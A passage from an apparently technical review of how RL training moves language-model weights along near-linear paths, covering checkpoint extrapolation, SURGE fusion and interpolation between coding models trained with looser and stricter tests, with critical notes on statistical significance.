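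Across twelve RL setups, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median R² of linear fits was 0.73 to 0.87 for weights and 0.73 to 0.84 for token log-probabilities. The log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fell. Tokens whose log-probabilities changed the most tended to follow a line most closely, and many tokens in routine calculations barely changed.

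These values are high but still allow considerable deviation from a straight line. If a weight changes at a constant average rate and has an R² of 0.8, a typical checkpoint is off the line by about 14% of the weight's total change. Between 26% and 40% of tokens had an R² of 0.7 or less. Even a random walk with no overall direction would have an average R² of about 0.44, close to the median of 0.43 for weights in the supervised run that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. RLVR weights clearly move in a more consistent direction, but the supervised run had a learning rate a thousand times higher than the usual one in the RL runs, so the difference may not be due to RL itself.

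Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noisy rewards. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, including mistakes in a response that ends up correct. Over many updates, the noise largely cancels and the most common successful patterns remain. Adding artificial noise to supervised training raised the median R² for weights from 0.43 to 0.58, still well below the RL results, so noise seems to be only part of the explanation.

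They also prove that GRPO's update stays close to one fixed direction if the model remains near its starting weights. The error the proof allows grows with distance from those weights and is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. At a success rate of 99%, the standard deviation is a fifth of what it is at 50%, so this part of the error can be five times as large. The guarantee is therefore weakest late in a long, successful run.

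If a training run followed a perfectly straight path, interpolating between its checkpoints would be as smooth as training itself. For example, an equal mix of the checkpoints at steps 200 and 400 would give the model at step 300. The experiments by Wang and colleagues make such interpolation plausible, but they tested the prediction by extending the line beyond the later checkpoint.

### Extrapolation compared with more training

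They extended the line in two ways. Output extrapolation takes the logits of an earlier and a later checkpoint and exaggerates the difference between them at every token. If the earlier checkpoint is the starting model, this is the same calculation that Huang and colleagues applied to selected tokens of DAPO-32B. Generating text this way requires running both checkpoints. The table compares output extrapolation with continued training.

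| Benchmark | Continued training | Output extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 41.9% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| MATH500 | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 17.9% | 19.8% |

The average gain is 1.9 points. The coding result is less impressive given that ordinary checkpoints scored between 27% and 29% on LiveCodeBench in another of the paper's comparisons. If both comparisons used the same settings, extrapolation improved on a model that had become much worse at coding, and recovered little of the loss.

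Weight extrapolation extends the line between two checkpoints' weights past the later checkpoint and produces a single ordinary model. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked when the line was extended to about step 900 and then declined. Small errors in the estimated direction grow as the line gets longer.

To correct these errors, the researchers alternated real training with extrapolation. After 200 real steps, this method averaged 43.8% on the same four benchmarks, compared with 42.1% for ordinary training. Ordinary training reached 43.5% after 400 steps, so the extrapolated steps improved the score about as much as real ones. After 1,200 real steps, the advantage had shrunk to one percentage point.

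The time saved also depends on the target score. One schedule passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps, and ordinary training needed only 1.6 times as many. The straight line is most useful for early gains, and a long run eventually needs real training to find the right direction.

### Linearity near entropy collapse

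Wang and colleagues report that the weights stop changing linearly near entropy collapse. They suggest that growing logits could cause the collapse, which then makes the weight changes nonlinear, or that the nonlinearity could come first and give an early warning, but they do not determine which is correct. They also suggest that output extrapolation does better than continued training because it follows the earlier, stable direction and avoids late damage such as entropy collapse or overfitting.

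If the path does bend, mixing a checkpoint from before the collapse with one from after it may produce a model unlike any from the run. This observation is the closest link so far between entropy collapse and interpolation, but it lacks a controlled comparison. The researchers' own runs had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, but used an upper clipping limit of 0.28, the setting at which Jin and colleagues saw entropy rise. Much of the evidence for straight paths may therefore come from training in which entropy never collapsed.

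### Fusing two late checkpoints

In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined checkpoints from much later in training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths with GRPO, using the existing JustRL recipe, which has no KL penalty or entropy bonus but raises the upper clipping limit. Their method, SURGE, combines an accurate *anchor* from step 3,600 with a *donor* from step 2,600 that writes shorter responses.

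SURGE relies on singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction, and orders them by size. For each of the model's main weight matrices, the method has three steps:

1. Subtract the weights from before RL, which leaves one update for the anchor and one for the donor.
2. Decompose the anchor's update and select its largest input and output directions. A setting called *fusion control* determines what fraction to select.
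3. Use the anchor's update wherever a selected input direction meets a selected output direction, and the donor's update everywhere else.

Here is an invented example with two input and two output directions, of which the method selects one each.

| | Input 1 to output 1 | Input 2 to output 1 | Input 1 to output 2 | Input 2 to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor's update | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Donor's update | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |
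| Halfway interpolation | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| SURGE | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 |

Ordinary interpolation weakens every difference between the checkpoints. SURGE takes each component at full strength from one checkpoint or the other, so it can produce models that are not on the straight line between them.

Yang and colleagues tested the models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with four responses per problem. The table gives their percentages as numbers of correct responses.

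| Model | Correct out of 120 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | 57 | 47.5% |
| Anchor, the best of 19 checkpoints | 61 | 50.8% |
| SURGE, fusion control 0.7 | 62 | 51.7% |
| SURGE, fusion control 0.8 | 65 | 54.2% |
| SURGE, fusion control 0.9 | 61 | 50.8% |
| Interpolation, 25% donor | 54 | 45.0% |
| Interpolation, 50% donor | 53 | 44.2% |
| Interpolation, 75% donor | 56 | 46.7% |

The headline gain of 3.3 points amounts to four more correct responses. Judging by how much scores varied between the four rounds of testing, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for individual benchmarks. After their initial maths experiments, they also chose the rule that selects a fusion control of 0.8, the setting that scored highest of the nine they tried.

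The other benchmarks are better evidence. SURGE outscored the anchor on all nine maths benchmarks, by an average of 2.1 points. A rough calculation from the published variation gives a standard error of about 1 point. On a second 1.5B model, from the Nemotron family, eight of the nine scores improved and the average gain was 1.8 points. On a 7B coding model, SURGE scored 83.7% on one benchmark, compared with 82.8% for the best of 19 checkpoints, and tied with the anchor on another. A small real improvement seems likely, though each model family had only one training run and one pair of checkpoints.

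This would still be a case of finding a good model between two others. Yang and colleagues note that accuracy does not rise steadily as the fusion control increases, even though the fused model keeps more of the anchor's update. On AIME 2024, the number of correct responses rises by three between settings of 0.7 and 0.8 and falls by four between 0.8 and 0.9. These changes are too small to distinguish from noise, as is the dip in the middle of ordinary interpolation, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy changes smoothly.

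Response length is a more precise measure because it doesn't depend on a few answers being right or wrong. In the Nemotron model, the average length on AIME 2024 rises fairly steadily from 9,212 tokens for the donor to 11,395 at a setting of 0.8. It is 11,198 at 0.9 and then jumps to 13,030 for the anchor itself, even though the fused model at 0.9 already keeps 98% of the anchor's update, measured by the sum of its squared values.

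### Two versions of one goal

The clearest example of smooth interpolation comes from separate runs with closely related rewards. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve competitive programming problems. Some runs tested programs only on small inputs, so a slow program could earn full reward. Others used stricter tests, up to the full set. For each model size and setting, such as coding with or without tools, all the runs started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same problems.

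The models trained with looser tests solved nearly the same share of hard problems as those trained with stricter tests, but more of their programs ran out of time or memory and fewer gave wrong answers. When Zheng and colleagues interpolated from a loosely trained model to a strictly trained one, time and memory failures gradually gave way to wrong answers. Interpolating between two checkpoints could therefore reproduce a trade-off that had otherwise required a series of training runs.

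The pattern continued beyond both models. Here α is 0 for the loose model and 1 for the strict one. For a 32B model that could use tools, the solve rate stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. At more extreme values, the model increasingly ran out of tokens before producing a usable answer. The safe range was narrower for a 7B model. At α = 2, programs that were correct under both models ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27).

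Although the solve rate stayed flat, the set of problems solved changed considerably. The tool-using model solved 24% of the hard problems at every value of α, 47% at only some values, and 29% at none. Models at neighbouring values shared more than 80% of their solved problems, and the overlap fell steadily to about 55% at the extremes. The model as a whole therefore meets the definition of smoothness, though some individual problems may still switch abruptly between solved and unsolved.

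Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the two models should differ in only one controlled respect. The models' rewards are also unusually compatible, because any program that passes the strict tests passes the loose ones too. A fast, correct program therefore satisfies both rewards.

### Why different goals are harder

Checkpoints from a run of thousands of steps can still be useful to combine. The SURGE checkpoints came from more than 2,500 steps into training, and in *WARP*, longer training helped. Neither result suggests that checkpoints steadily become harder to interpolate as compute grows. But neither experiment compared interpolation before and after a measured entropy collapse, so a collapsed model could behave differently.

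Success within one run is also weak evidence that policies trained for different goals can be combined. If a run follows a straight path, the updates at two checkpoints point in the same direction and differ only in length, so every mixture is close to a model the run has already produced. Updates from separate runs are usually almost at right angles, and Ramé and colleagues found this even for runs with the same reward. The average of two equally long updates at right angles is only 71% as long as either, and it gives a model that neither run produced.

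Whether the policies share a goal matters even more. Two checkpoints from one run were trained on the same reward, so their goals don't conflict. The formula for the error of averaged Q-functions at low temperature confirms this, since the error is zero when the two tasks are identical, however low the entropy is.

In the lever room, suppose an early checkpoint trained only on the first task pulls L 90% of the time and each of the other levers 5%, and a later one pulls L 98% of the time and the others 1% each. The geometric average of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, pulls L 95% of the time, which is what both checkpoints learned to do. But averaging the later checkpoint in the same way with its mirror image from the second task, which pulls R 98% of the time, gives a policy that pulls M, the best compromise, only 5% of the time. Combining two soft-optimal policies at α = 0.1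 would give one that pulls M 91% of the time. The later checkpoint has lost the information that M is nearly as good as L, but mixing it with its own earlier version would never reveal this.
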